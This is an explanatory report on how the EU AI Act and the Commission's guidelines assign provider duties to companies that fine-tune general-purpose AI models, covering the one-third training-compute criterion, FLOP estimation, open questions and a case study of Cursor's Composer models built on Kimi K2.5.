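# Obligations on those who fine-tune or modify general-purpose AI models

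## Who modifies AI models, and whom the EU's rules address

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do a wide range of tasks, such as answering questions, writing software or producing images, and that other companies can build into their own products. Few organisations make one from scratch. A leading system now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, judge that building a new model generally makes no economic sense, so organisations frequently adapt an existing one. Both the builder and the adapter then shape the result, and lawmakers have to decide which of them is responsible for it.

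In the European Union, the obligations of a company that modifies a general-purpose AI model depend on whether it counts as the model's provider. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since August 2024. It puts duties on providers of general-purpose models but does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that this generally happens when the added training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so companies have good reason to follow them.

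### How developers make a model

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of many simple, connected processing units. The strength of each connection is stored as a number called a weight. Weights make up nearly all of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model and train it further. A model is called open-weight when its developer publishes that file for download.

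Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers run enormous amounts of text, and often images or audio, through the network. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and a training algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch of errors. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. After pre-training, a model has broad knowledge but is awkward to use, because it continues text and does not reliably answer questions.

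The second stage, post-training, turns the model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of the answers they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and developers reward the good ones. They identify these by human preference or, for mathematics and code, by automatically checking whether the answer is right. At this stage, developers also train the model to refuse harmful requests. This training and the filters placed around the model make up its safeguards.

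Post-training needs far less computing than pre-training, and the *International AI Safety Report* attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use. A developer with modest means can therefore post-train a model that someone else has pre-trained.

### Ways of changing someone else's model

Hacker and Holweg arrange the common techniques for adapting a model from light to heavy. The lightest are writing careful instructions (a prompt) for an unmodified model and changing a setting such as "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. The next step up is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a company's own documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question. A law firm can use this to get answers grounded in its own files. None of these methods changes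 the model's weights.

Fine-tuning changes what a model has learned. A company takes an existing model, called the base model, and continues training it on its own examples, using the same supervised or reinforcement methods the original developer used. It may update all the weights or, to save money, freeze them and train a small set of additional ones, as in the popular technique low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Some developers also sell fine-tuning as an online service, in which the customer uploads examples and never holds the weights. It is then unclear whether the developer or the customer has modified the model. The European Commission would decide case by case, and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor.

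In continued pre-training, a company resumes the first stage of training on a large new body of text, such as computer code or a language that the original data covered poorly. This can take a great deal of computing. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. It takes very little computing and may involve no new training. Hacker and Holweg put distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, at the heavy end of their scale.

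The scale measures how deeply a model is customised, not how much computing that takes. A merged model can behave quite differently from each of the models it combines, although merging them takes almost no computing.

### Measuring training in FLOP

Regulators have nevertheless settled on computing as their main yardstick, because developers can estimate it before a model is finished. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on the kind of number computers use for decimals. The total that goes into training a model is its training compute. For the standard design of language model, the Commission accepts a simple approximation:

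C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, counted again each time the developer reuses them. To process one token, the network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to correct the weights afterwards takes roughly four more operations per parameter, which brings the total to six. The formula assumes a "dense" model, one that uses all its parameters on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and analysts usually count only the active parameters for those models.

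The European Commission gives the example of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. If another company fine-tunes all of this model's weights on 100 million tokens, the length of perhaps a thousand books, it adds about 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP, one part in 33,000 of the original. The parameter count is the same in both calculations, so the ratio of added to original compute equals the ratio of added to original tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed set of texts therefore takes a tiny fraction of the original training compute.

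Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. Either way, the Commission allows an error of up to 30 percent.

The lower of the two thresholds based on these numbers, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the guidelines. A model trained with more than that counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from a text description. The Commission chose the figure as typical of a one-billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of data. The 3.8-billion-parameter example falls just short of it, while another of the Commission's examples, with only 1.7 billion parameters but 36 trillion tokens of training data, is well over it at 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The criterion is indicative, so a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose however much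 computing its developer used, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold may be. Around the time the guidelines appeared, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above this threshold and another 126 possibly above it, as The Stack reported in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

The upper threshold is a hundred times higher, at 10^25 FLOP, and is set in the Act itself. A dense model with 100 billion parameters would reach it after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Above this threshold, the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and classes it as a model with systemic risk. A provider can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.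 The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a summary for companies, describes the 10^25 figure as under review.

### Providers, deployers and modifiers

The Act regulates models and systems separately. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose a workable distinction: a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface through which people use it. Who is at fault can depend on this distinction. They cite a Chinese court that convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because components they had built around the model had led it to generate the material.

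*Article 3* of the Act, in the European Commission's edition, defines a provider as a person or body that develops a model or a system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. A deployer is a person or body that uses a system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. The article does not define "modifier", but the Commission's guidelines use the term "downstream modifier" for an actor that changes a general-purpose model and is neither the original provider nor working for it.

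One company can hold several of these roles. Suppose a Dutch software firm downloads an American laboratory's open-weight model, fine-tunes it on medical notes and sells hospitals an assistant that drafts discharge letters. The laboratory is the provider of the model, the firm is both a modifier and the provider of a system, and the hospitals are deployers. As a system provider, the firm may have duties under other parts of the Act, depending on what the system is for. It has the duties of a model provider only if its fine-tuning was extensive enough to make it one.

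The laboratory's location doesn't matter because the Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market. Uploading weights to a public repository counts as doing so, and the provider is the uploader, not the repository. If the laboratory had clearly ruled out any use of its model in the EU, the European Commission would treat the Dutch firm as the model's provider once the firm sold its system there.

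When the original provider trains its own model further, the Commission regards the result as the same model at a later stage of its lifecycle, and the provider's existing duties continue. If someone else does the same training, they may become the provider of a new model.

### Two tiers of duties

In the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, *Article 53* sets out the duties shared by model providers, and *Article 55* adds further duties for providers of systemic-risk models.

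| Duty | Who carries it |
| --- | --- |
| Keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, for the authorities on request | All model providers, apart from many open-source ones |
| Give companies that build on the model the information they need about its abilities and limits | All model providers, apart from many open-source ones |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | All model providers |
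| Publish a summary of the training content | All model providers |
| Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) | Systemic-risk models only |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Systemic-risk models only |
| Track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office | Systemic-risk models only |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack | Systemic-risk models only |

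The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces these rules. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 or by showing that other measures are sufficient. Providers whose models cross the upper threshold must also notify the Commission within two weeks.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

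Almost all the duties in the first tier concern information and copyright. Article 53 requires a provider in that tier to document its testing, but not to look for dangerous capabilities or reduce them. Article 55 imposes those safety duties only on providers of systemic-risk models.

### Followers and the safety floor

There is a good case for limiting safety duties to a few companies. Adversarial testing and serious cybersecurity take specialists and money, which a large laboratory has and a ten-person company usually lacks. If every firm that fine-tuned a model had to do what the laboratories do, many would stop, and the work would pass to the companies that the rules were meant to restrain. The European Commission addresses this concern in its *General FAQ* on the guidelines, which says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances and that the aim is to let the vast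 majority of developers build on existing models without excessive burden.

The difficulty comes from followers, developers that reach a capability after the leading laboratories, often by building on published models. A follower that starts from someone else's weights may need little computing of its own. The standard may also have moved by the time it arrives, because "high-impact capabilities" are defined as those of the most advanced models at the time, and the European Commission does not treat them as a fixed level. If a leading model could help someone plan an attack, a follower's model that matches it two years later can presumably give the same help, unless defences have improved, but it may no longer rank among the most advanced. If its weights are public, nobody can recall them, and the *International AI Safety Report* warns that safeguards on such models are easier to remove.

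One possible response is a safety floor, a minimum of risk assessment and mitigation required of every developer of sufficiently capable models, whether it leads the field or follows. A low capability threshold would include the ten-person company, while one based on rank among current models would exempt followers. Hacker and Holweg would scale duties to the extent of a modification and to the likelihood and severity of the harm, which seems reasonable but requires someone to measure both. The EU's guidelines use training compute as a proxy. Whether that gives followers a safety floor or an exemption depends first on when a modifier becomes a provider, because a modifier that never becomes one has neither tier of duties.

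## The EU's one-third rule for modified models

The one-third criterion does not appear in the AI Act. The Act deals with modified general-purpose models mainly in two recitals, the numbered explanations that precede a law's articles and help courts interpret them. Recital 97 notes that developers may modify or fine-tune such models "into new models". Recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to the modification itself, so a modifier can comply by, for example, adding information about its changes and new training data to the existing documentation. Neither recital specifies how much a model must change to count as new.

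Lawmakers were more specific about AI systems than about models. The Brussels think tank CERRE notes in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that someone whose changes turn a system into a high-risk one may become its new provider under the Act. "High-risk" is a legal category that covers uses such as recruitment and border management. The Act's articles therefore show where a firm stands if it repurposes a general chatbot to rank job applicants, but not if it retrains the underlying model. Working from the Act alone, the law firm Freshfields expected case-by-case decisions on whether a modified model was new. It suggested considering the technical and organisational effort behind the change, or whether the change altered the specifications in the model's documentation.

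The European Commission started from the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. By that standard, some modifications give the modifier a provider's duties, but many do not. The Commission still needed a test that a small company could use to determine whether its own modification did.

### From fixed amounts to a fraction

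The European Commission first proposed fixed compute thresholds. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, which ran from 22 April to 22 May 2025, set out the AI Office's preliminary approach. The AI Office would have presumed that any model able to generate text or images was general-purpose if its training used more than 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the present figure. A modifier who used a third of that amount, about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, would have become a provider, whatever the size of the base model, with documentation and copyright duties for the modification.

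The draft set separate compute thresholds for the safety duties in Article 55. If the base was already a systemic-risk model, those duties would have begun at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP of added training, a third of the Act's 10^25 threshold. If the base was an ordinary model, they would have begun once the original and added training together passed 10^25 FLOP, provided that the modifier knew or should have known the original figure. The AI Office explained that it counted the total because the provider of an ordinary model has no duty to assess systemic risks, so nobody would have assessed them if a modifier pushed that model over the threshold.

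In July the Commission replaced these fixed thresholds with a fraction of the base model's training compute. It used the same fraction for both tiers of duties and dropped the condition about the combined total. It also raised the threshold for a general-purpose model to 10^23 FLOP, because the lower figure was based on small models, several of which came from academic groups and research non-profits and did not represent the models the Commission meant to regulate. Under the draft, a provider that trained its own model further could have created a distinct model by passing the same thresholds that applied to outsiders. The final guidelines treat all such training as part of the original model's lifecycle.

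The July guidelines are much more lenient on modifiers than the April draft was. For an ordinary base model that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the April draft would have given a modifier documentation duties after about 3 × 10^21 FLOP of added training. The July guidelines set that threshold at 10^24 FLOP, more than 300 times as much. The July threshold is at least as high as the April one for almost every model. The main exception is a systemic-risk model that the Commission has designated even though its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP, because a third of that compute can be less than the April draft's fixed threshold for safety duties.

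The one-third test does not seem to have changed since the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) on 18 July 2025. The download page gives that date and lists no revised version. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, but the 10^23 threshold and open-source rules it describes are the ones from 2025.

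The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and extended some relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones. Mayer Brown lists no change for companies that modify models. An independent online guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, counts 11 changes and reports that lawmakers rolled back nothing already in force. The most relevant proposal the European Commission had listed for the regulation was to give the AI Office oversight of AI systems built on general-purpose models, which affects who supervises a company but not whether it is a provider.

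### How the test works

Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality (the range of things it can do), its capabilities or its systemic risk. A significant change in any one of them is enough. The European Commission does not define "significant" or tie it to a score on any test. It offers an indicative criterion, which the modifier meets if

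C_mod > C_base / 3

where C_mod is the compute used for the modification and C_base is the training compute of the original model.

It is unclear how much flexibility the word "indicative" allows. The law firm Orrick, in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), reads it literally and concludes that compute is not the only thing that could make a change significant enough. On that reading, a fine-tune that used little compute but had large effects could make its author a provider, while one that used a lot of compute but changed little might not. But the European Commission writes in its FAQ that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute, which a small developer could reasonably take as a fixed line. The Commission explained that exceptions to the 10^23 criterion can go in either direction and gave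 a page of examples, but it did neither for modifiers. Orrick's reading fits the guidelines better, since they make the significant change the condition and the fraction only a sign of it. Still, a developer that relied on the FAQ could fairly complain if the Commission later took the stricter view.

The guidelines provide a fallback threshold for a modifier that cannot be expected to know how much compute went into the base model and cannot estimate it. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the base is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it is any other general-purpose model. A modifier cannot use the fallback merely because nobody has told it the figure. For instance, if the original developer of a dense language model has published the parameter count and the number of training tokens, six times the product of the two is an acceptable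 estimate.

The fallback threshold is nearly always lower than a third of the compute the original model actually used, because an ordinary general-purpose model will usually have used more than 10^23 FLOP and a systemic-risk model more than 10^25. A modifier that doesn't know the actual figure is therefore more likely to become a provider. It may also have no right to the information. According to the European Commission, the documentation that a provider keeps for the authorities covers computational resources, but the list of what it must give to companies building on the model covers the architecture, parameters and training data and doesn't mention compute. The AI Office could thus know the figure that determines a modifier's status when the modifier does not. A company planning a large modification of a closed model would be wise to ask for the figure in its contract.

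The new provider's duties depend on the base model. If the base is an ordinary model, the provider has to document only its modification, for the authorities and for companies that build on the result. Its copyright policy and its public summary of training content cover only the data it used. If the Dutch firm that fine-tuned an American model on medical notes crossed the one-third threshold, it would describe its own training and notes but would not have to describe the laboratory's pre-training. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. The exemption of open-source models from some of these duties applies to modified models too.

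If the base is a systemic-risk model, the European Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier takes on the additional Article 55 duties, including adversarial testing and cybersecurity. The modifier must also notify the Commission once it meets the criterion or learns that it will. It may learn this before training finishes, because companies allocate compute in advance. In the notification, the company gives the amount of compute to two significant figures and explains how it made the estimate.

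A provider that notifies the Commission can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. It has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on safeguards it has already built, because the Commission regards these as managing systemic risk rather than proving that there is none.

Recital 109 would limit a modifier's duties to its own change, but the guidelines mention that limit only for the documentation and copyright duties. The April draft stated that a modifier of a systemic-risk model would have to assess the modified model's risks afresh, using whatever information it could get about the original. The July text lacks that sentence but imposes the same Article 55 duties without restricting them to the change. It is hard to see how such a restriction would work, because a tester can list the documents added to the training data but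 cannot examine the dangerous abilities that came from fine-tuning separately from those already there.

### Why the Commission chose a fraction

The European Commission expects a model to change noticeably after further training equal to a third of the original amount, and it uses that expectation to justify each group of duties. Authorities and companies building on the model may need documentation of its new properties. So much training probably also involves a lot of new data, which justifies the copyright policy and the public summary. If the base model has systemic risk, its original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will affect that risk, so the modifier has to assess it.

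These arguments would support a fixed threshold as well as a relative one. The argument for a relative threshold is that fine-tuning a larger model on the same data takes more FLOP. Under the April draft, a company would have reached the fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP after training a one-billion-parameter model on about 560 billion tokens, or a 70-billion-parameter model on 8 billion. The fixed threshold would have covered companies because they chose a large base model, even if they changed it only slightly. A relative threshold removes that effect, and the Commission hopes it will treat models equally regardless of their number of parameters.

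It does so only for base models that had the same amount of training data. When a company fine-tunes all the weights of a dense model, the ratio of compute equals the ratio of tokens, so the modifier meets the criterion if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. A small model trained on a lot of data can therefore leave modifiers more room than a larger model trained on less. In two of the Commission's examples, developers trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on about 10 trillion tokens and one with 600 million parameters on 36 trillion. A modifier would cross the threshold after about 3.3 trillion tokens on the larger model and 12 trillion on the smaller one.

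Setting the threshold as a fraction also means that developers can use more compute to modify a model if its original training used more. This is reasonable for identifying new products, since a given amount of training will probably alter a large model less than a small one. It is harder to defend as a safety rule, because a modest change to a very capable model may do more harm than a complete overhaul of a weak one. Partly for this reason, Hacker and Holweg would also weigh the likelihood and severity of harm.

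The European Commission acknowledged in July 2025 that few modifications might meet the criterion. It called the test "primarily forward-looking" and expected the number to grow as modifiers used more compute. In the April consultation, it had gone further and assumed that no modification by an outside company yet changed systemic risk significantly. Some companies now modify models on a much larger scale. The coding company Cursor, for example, has put more training into its Composer models than the base model had received.

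### What counts as training compute

The European Commission has two definitions of training compute, so the values of C_mod and C_base depend on which one applies. For an ordinary general-purpose model, training compute is the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For a systemic-risk model, and for deciding whether a model is one, it is the cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

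The two definitions differ most clearly on synthetic data, which is training material generated by a model. Suppose a company has a model write 100 solutions to a problem and trains on the best 10. The narrower definition apparently excludes the compute used to write the solutions, because writing them updates no parameters. Unless the data are publicly accessible, the cumulative definition requires the company to count the compute for all 100, because it needed them to find the best 10.

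Counting the compute used to write the solutions can decide whether a modifier meets the criterion. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. If the company uses the same model to write the solutions, and the solutions are similar in length, it generates ten tokens for each one it trains on. For each training token, the narrower definition then counts 6 operations per parameter, and the cumulative definition counts 26 (20 for writing and 6 for training). A modifier whose parameter updates took 10 percent of the base model's compute would reach about 43 percent if it also had to count the writing.

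Reinforcement learning has the same structure, since the model generates many answers and learns from their scores. The guidelines contain no separate rule for it. For an ordinary base model, generating those answers could fall outside "directly contributing to parameter updates", but the updates are arguably impossible without them. Reinforcement learning is now a large part of how companies improve existing models, so this may be the most important gap in the counting rules.

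Even the cumulative definition excludes some compute. Providers do not have to count safety testing and other evaluations, or experiments that produced nothing except what the staff learned. They can also leave out auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning, and the training of the stronger model in distillation.

Developers who merge models or start training from existing weights must include the compute used to produce those models or weights in the cumulative total. The total for a fine-tuned model therefore starts at the figure for its base model. This rule applies to determining whether the finished model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The one-third criterion covers only the compute that the modifier added.

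The 30 percent margin of error that the Commission allows is sensible for a single estimate, but the one-third criterion divides one estimate by another, so errors can compound. If either the base figure or the modification figure is 30 percent too high and the other is 30 percent too low, a company that reports a ratio of exactly one third could have a true ratio as low as about 18 percent or as high as about 62 percent. Errors this large in opposite directions are unlikely, and some errors cancel if a company estimates both numbers in the same way. Still, a modifier whose reported ratio is close to one third cannot be sure whether its true ratio is above or below the threshold.

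### Three worked examples

The following figures show, in FLOP, how much added training is needed to meet the criterion for three hypothetical base models, and how much the April draft would have required.

| Base model's training compute | July 2025, base figure known | July 2025, base figure unknown | April 2025 draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 10^24 (ordinary model) | 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 3 × 10^21 for documentation, 7 × 10^24 for safety duties |
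| 3 × 10^26 (systemic-risk model) | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^21 for documentation, 3 × 10^24 for safety duties |
| 9 × 10^24 (ordinary model) | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 3 × 10^21 for documentation, 10^24 for safety duties |

A dense model with 70 billion parameters and a training compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP was trained on about 7.1 trillion tokens. A modifier that knows the original compute can train all the weights on about 2.4 trillion more tokens before it meets the criterion. One that neither knows the figure nor can estimate it meets the criterion after about 79 billion. If two companies each add 2 × 10^23 FLOP to this model and only one has the information, only the uninformed company meets the criterion, although the modified models may be identical. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that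 the Commission recognised how difficult the fraction is to apply when the original compute is unknown. The Commission's solution favours more documentation, which does little harm for an ordinary model because the duties are light.

If the base model was trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a modifier that knows the figure may use just under a third of that, almost 10^26 FLOP, without meeting the criterion. This is nearly ten times the amount at which the Act presumes that a model built from scratch has systemic risk. A company that used 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train its own model would have to notify the Commission, test the model and protect it against theft. If it uses the same amount to improve somebody else's model, it may have no provider's duties at all. The original provider will at least have assessed the base, but it did so before the added training and had no control over what the modifier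 did. The fixed threshold in the April draft would have brought this modifier under the safety duties after about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Suppose a company modifies a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the systemic-risk threshold, and uses another 2 × 10^24 FLOP to do so. That is 22 percent of the original compute, so the company does not meet the one-third criterion. But the original compute counts towards the modified model's total, which is now 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the Act presumes that a model with that much training compute has systemic risk. The original provider's model was below the threshold, and the company that modified it is apparently not a provider, so no one clearly has the duty to assess the modified model.

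The AI Office foresaw this case in April, and its condition about the combined total would have covered it. The Commission did not explain in the guidelines why it removed the condition. There is a good argument that the modifier is still a provider, because a significant change in systemic risk is enough, and moving a model from below the Act's threshold to above it looks like such a change. But a company's lawyers would certainly point out that the Commission removed a draft rule with exactly this effect.

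For a single modification, the problem affects few base models. If a modifier adds at most a third of the base model's training compute, the total can exceed 10^25 FLOP only if the base model already used more than 7.5 × 10^24. A modifier that adds more than a third becomes a provider under the one-third rule, and if the total is above 10^25, the Act's presumption applies to its model.

### Questions the guidelines leave open

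Merging models produces the same result with almost no training. Suppose a developer averages the weights of two ordinary models, each trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the rule on combined weights, the merged model's cumulative compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the systemic-risk threshold. The developer has added almost no compute, and the one-third criterion does not obviously apply to that contribution. The Commission also does not explain which of the two is the "original model". The merged model may not be among the most advanced, since adding up the compute used to train both models may greatly overstate its capabilities.

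It is also unclear how the rule applies when a modifier makes a model narrower. A company might retrain a general model so heavily for one task, such as transcribing speech, that the model could no longer do much else. The company would have significantly changed the model's generality, and perhaps used more than a third of the original compute. In the April draft, the European Commission noted that a modifier does not have a provider's duties if the result is no longer a general-purpose model. The July text omits that remark, but the Act's definition should lead to the same conclusion, because the company would not be providing a general-purpose model.

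Companies may get answers to such questions privately before anyone publishes them. The European Commission says that, even now that it can impose fines, its first choice for assessing compliance is "technical compliance dialogues" between the AI Office and providers. CADE reports in *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* that, under an AI Office FAQ, the obligations for a model that another company has modified also depend on the level of modification and on operational control over the resulting system. The guidelines treat control only as a sign of who modified the model, and they do not cover who is responsible for a change below the one-third threshold. Orrick recommends that companies settle that responsibility by contract.

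Orrick observes that the guidelines do not specify whether a modifier must add up the compute from successive changes. If a company uses 20 percent of the original compute to modify a model in January and another 20 percent in June, the total is 40 percent, but neither round exceeds a third. The lifecycle rule for original providers does not directly cover a modifier, which is not a provider until it exceeds the one-third threshold. Orrick nevertheless advises modifiers to keep a running total, because the Commission emphasises the whole lifecycle and the Act counts compute cumulatively. This seems the safer interpretation, as a company could otherwise avoid the rule by splitting one training run into two.

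Adding modifications together is less attractive when different companies make them. Suppose one firm adds 30 percent to an open-weight model's training compute and publishes the result, then another firm adds a further 10 percent. If the second firm had to count both, it would become a provider largely because of the first firm's training, which fits badly with the idea in recital 109 that modifiers answer only for their own changes. But if it may ignore the first firm's training, a series of companies can transform a model without any of them becoming a provider. Starting from 3 × 10^24 FLOP, five rounds that each add just under a third to the latest version's compute bring the total to more than 1.2 × 10^25.

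## Cursor's Composer models: more added training than original training

When the European Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, it expected few modifiers to use as much as a third of a base model's training compute. Eight months later, the American software company Cursor reported using about three times its base model's training compute. Cursor sells a code editor in which AI agents write and change software. It also offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell competing coding tools. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, the newest of its own coding models, at a tenth of the price per token of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

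### How the base model came to light

Cursor's announcement did not mention that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, a developer who posts online as Fynn discovered this within hours by inspecting Cursor's network requests, one of which contained an internal model name that included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and quickly did the same for the new one. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot employees with the discovery. Cursor confirmed that it had used Kimi K2.5, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss".

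The dispute that followed was about attribution. VentureBeat noted that Kimi's licence permits commercial use but questioned whether Cursor had originally met its attribution terms. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, and said that Cursor used Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models.

During the argument, Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, gave the first figure for how much training the company had added. He said that roughly a quarter of the compute used to build Composer 2 came from the base model. The Decoder reported this as a quarter of the pre-training, which would make Cursor's share of the total even larger once its reinforcement learning is counted.

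In May 2026 Cursor released Composer 2.5 and this time named Kimi K2.5 in its launch post, *Introducing Composer 2.5*. On its product page, Cursor attributes 85 percent of the new model's compute to its own additional training. According to the website Build Fast with AI, which described Cursor's chart, another 7.5 percent went into Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, and the last 7.5 percent into the further training that turned it into Kimi K2.5.

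### What Cursor added

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains how the company chose and changed the base model. The team compared Kimi K2.5 with other open models, including GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. It tested the models' knowledge of programming libraries, how well they predicted Cursor's own code, and whether they could reconstruct a file after many edits.

Cursor then continued Kimi's pre-training on a data mixture that was mainly code. It spent most of this stage's compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then trained more briefly on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens so that the model could handle long sessions, and finished with a short round of supervised fine-tuning. Federico Cassano, who led the research, said in the Sequoia Capital podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that this stage was almost on the scale of pre-training.

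The team also tested whether such training improves the results of reinforcement learning. It gave a smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family three different amounts of code training, then put each version through identical reinforcement learning. The better a version was at predicting code beforehand, the more reward it later received. This gives a company with spare chips a reason to do more training before reinforcement learning.

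During reinforcement learning, Composer worked on programming tasks inside simulated copies of a user's computer, where it could edit files, run commands and search the web. It made several attempts at each task, and the training algorithm adjusted all the model's parameters to favour the better attempts. Cursor also rewarded good coding style and clear communication, and penalised the model for using more steps than a task needed.

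The company trained Composer 2.5 the same way, but with 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and Composer has to rebuild the feature so that the program passes its tests again.

How much the added training changed the model depends on the test. On CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 percent and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of work at the command line, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7. But on SWE-bench Multilingual, which uses bug reports from public projects, Composer 2 scored 73.7 and Moonshot reports 73.0 for Kimi, though Cursor got only 65.1 when it ran Kimi in its own software. Cursor also found that training increased the number of held-out tasks Composer solved when it had several tries at each. That suggests the model had learned to do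 things it could not do before, rather than just choosing more reliably among solutions it already knew. A company that quoted the SWE-bench figures to deny a significant change in capabilities would therefore have a weak case.

### Applying the one-third criterion

Moonshot has published enough to estimate the base model's compute. According to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the model has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them on each token. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15 trillion tokens of text, then trained it on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images to make K2.5. With the Commission's formula and the active parameters only, that gives

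6 × 32 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP

A final stage of training on long documents and videos adds about 2 percent. The estimate excludes Moonshot's reinforcement learning, so the true figure is somewhat higher. The estimate fits Cursor's chart, which gives equal shares to Kimi K2 and the training that turned it into K2.5, as would be expected if each stage used 15 trillion tokens.

Based on Cursor's percentages, the added training is three times the base if the base accounts for 25 percent of the total, and 5.7 times the base if it accounts for 15 percent.

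| Model | Added compute, as a multiple of the base | Added compute (FLOP) | Total compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 | – | – | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| Composer 2 | 3 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2.5 | 5.7 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

These figures are calculated from company statements, and Cursor does not explain how it measured the compute behind its percentages. But both Composer models exceed the threshold by a wide margin. A modifier of Kimi K2.5 meets the criterion at about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, equivalent to training on 10 trillion tokens. By these calculations, Cursor used nine times that much compute for Composer 2 and 17 times that much for Composer 2.5.

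Both totals also exceed 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk. Even if Composer 2's total were 30 percent lower, it would be 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. One outside estimate, in the X post *cursor is at frontier scale, both in terms of performance and compute* (elie, 2026), equated Composer 2.5's budget with training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 56 trillion tokens. That works out to 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is higher than the table's estimate.

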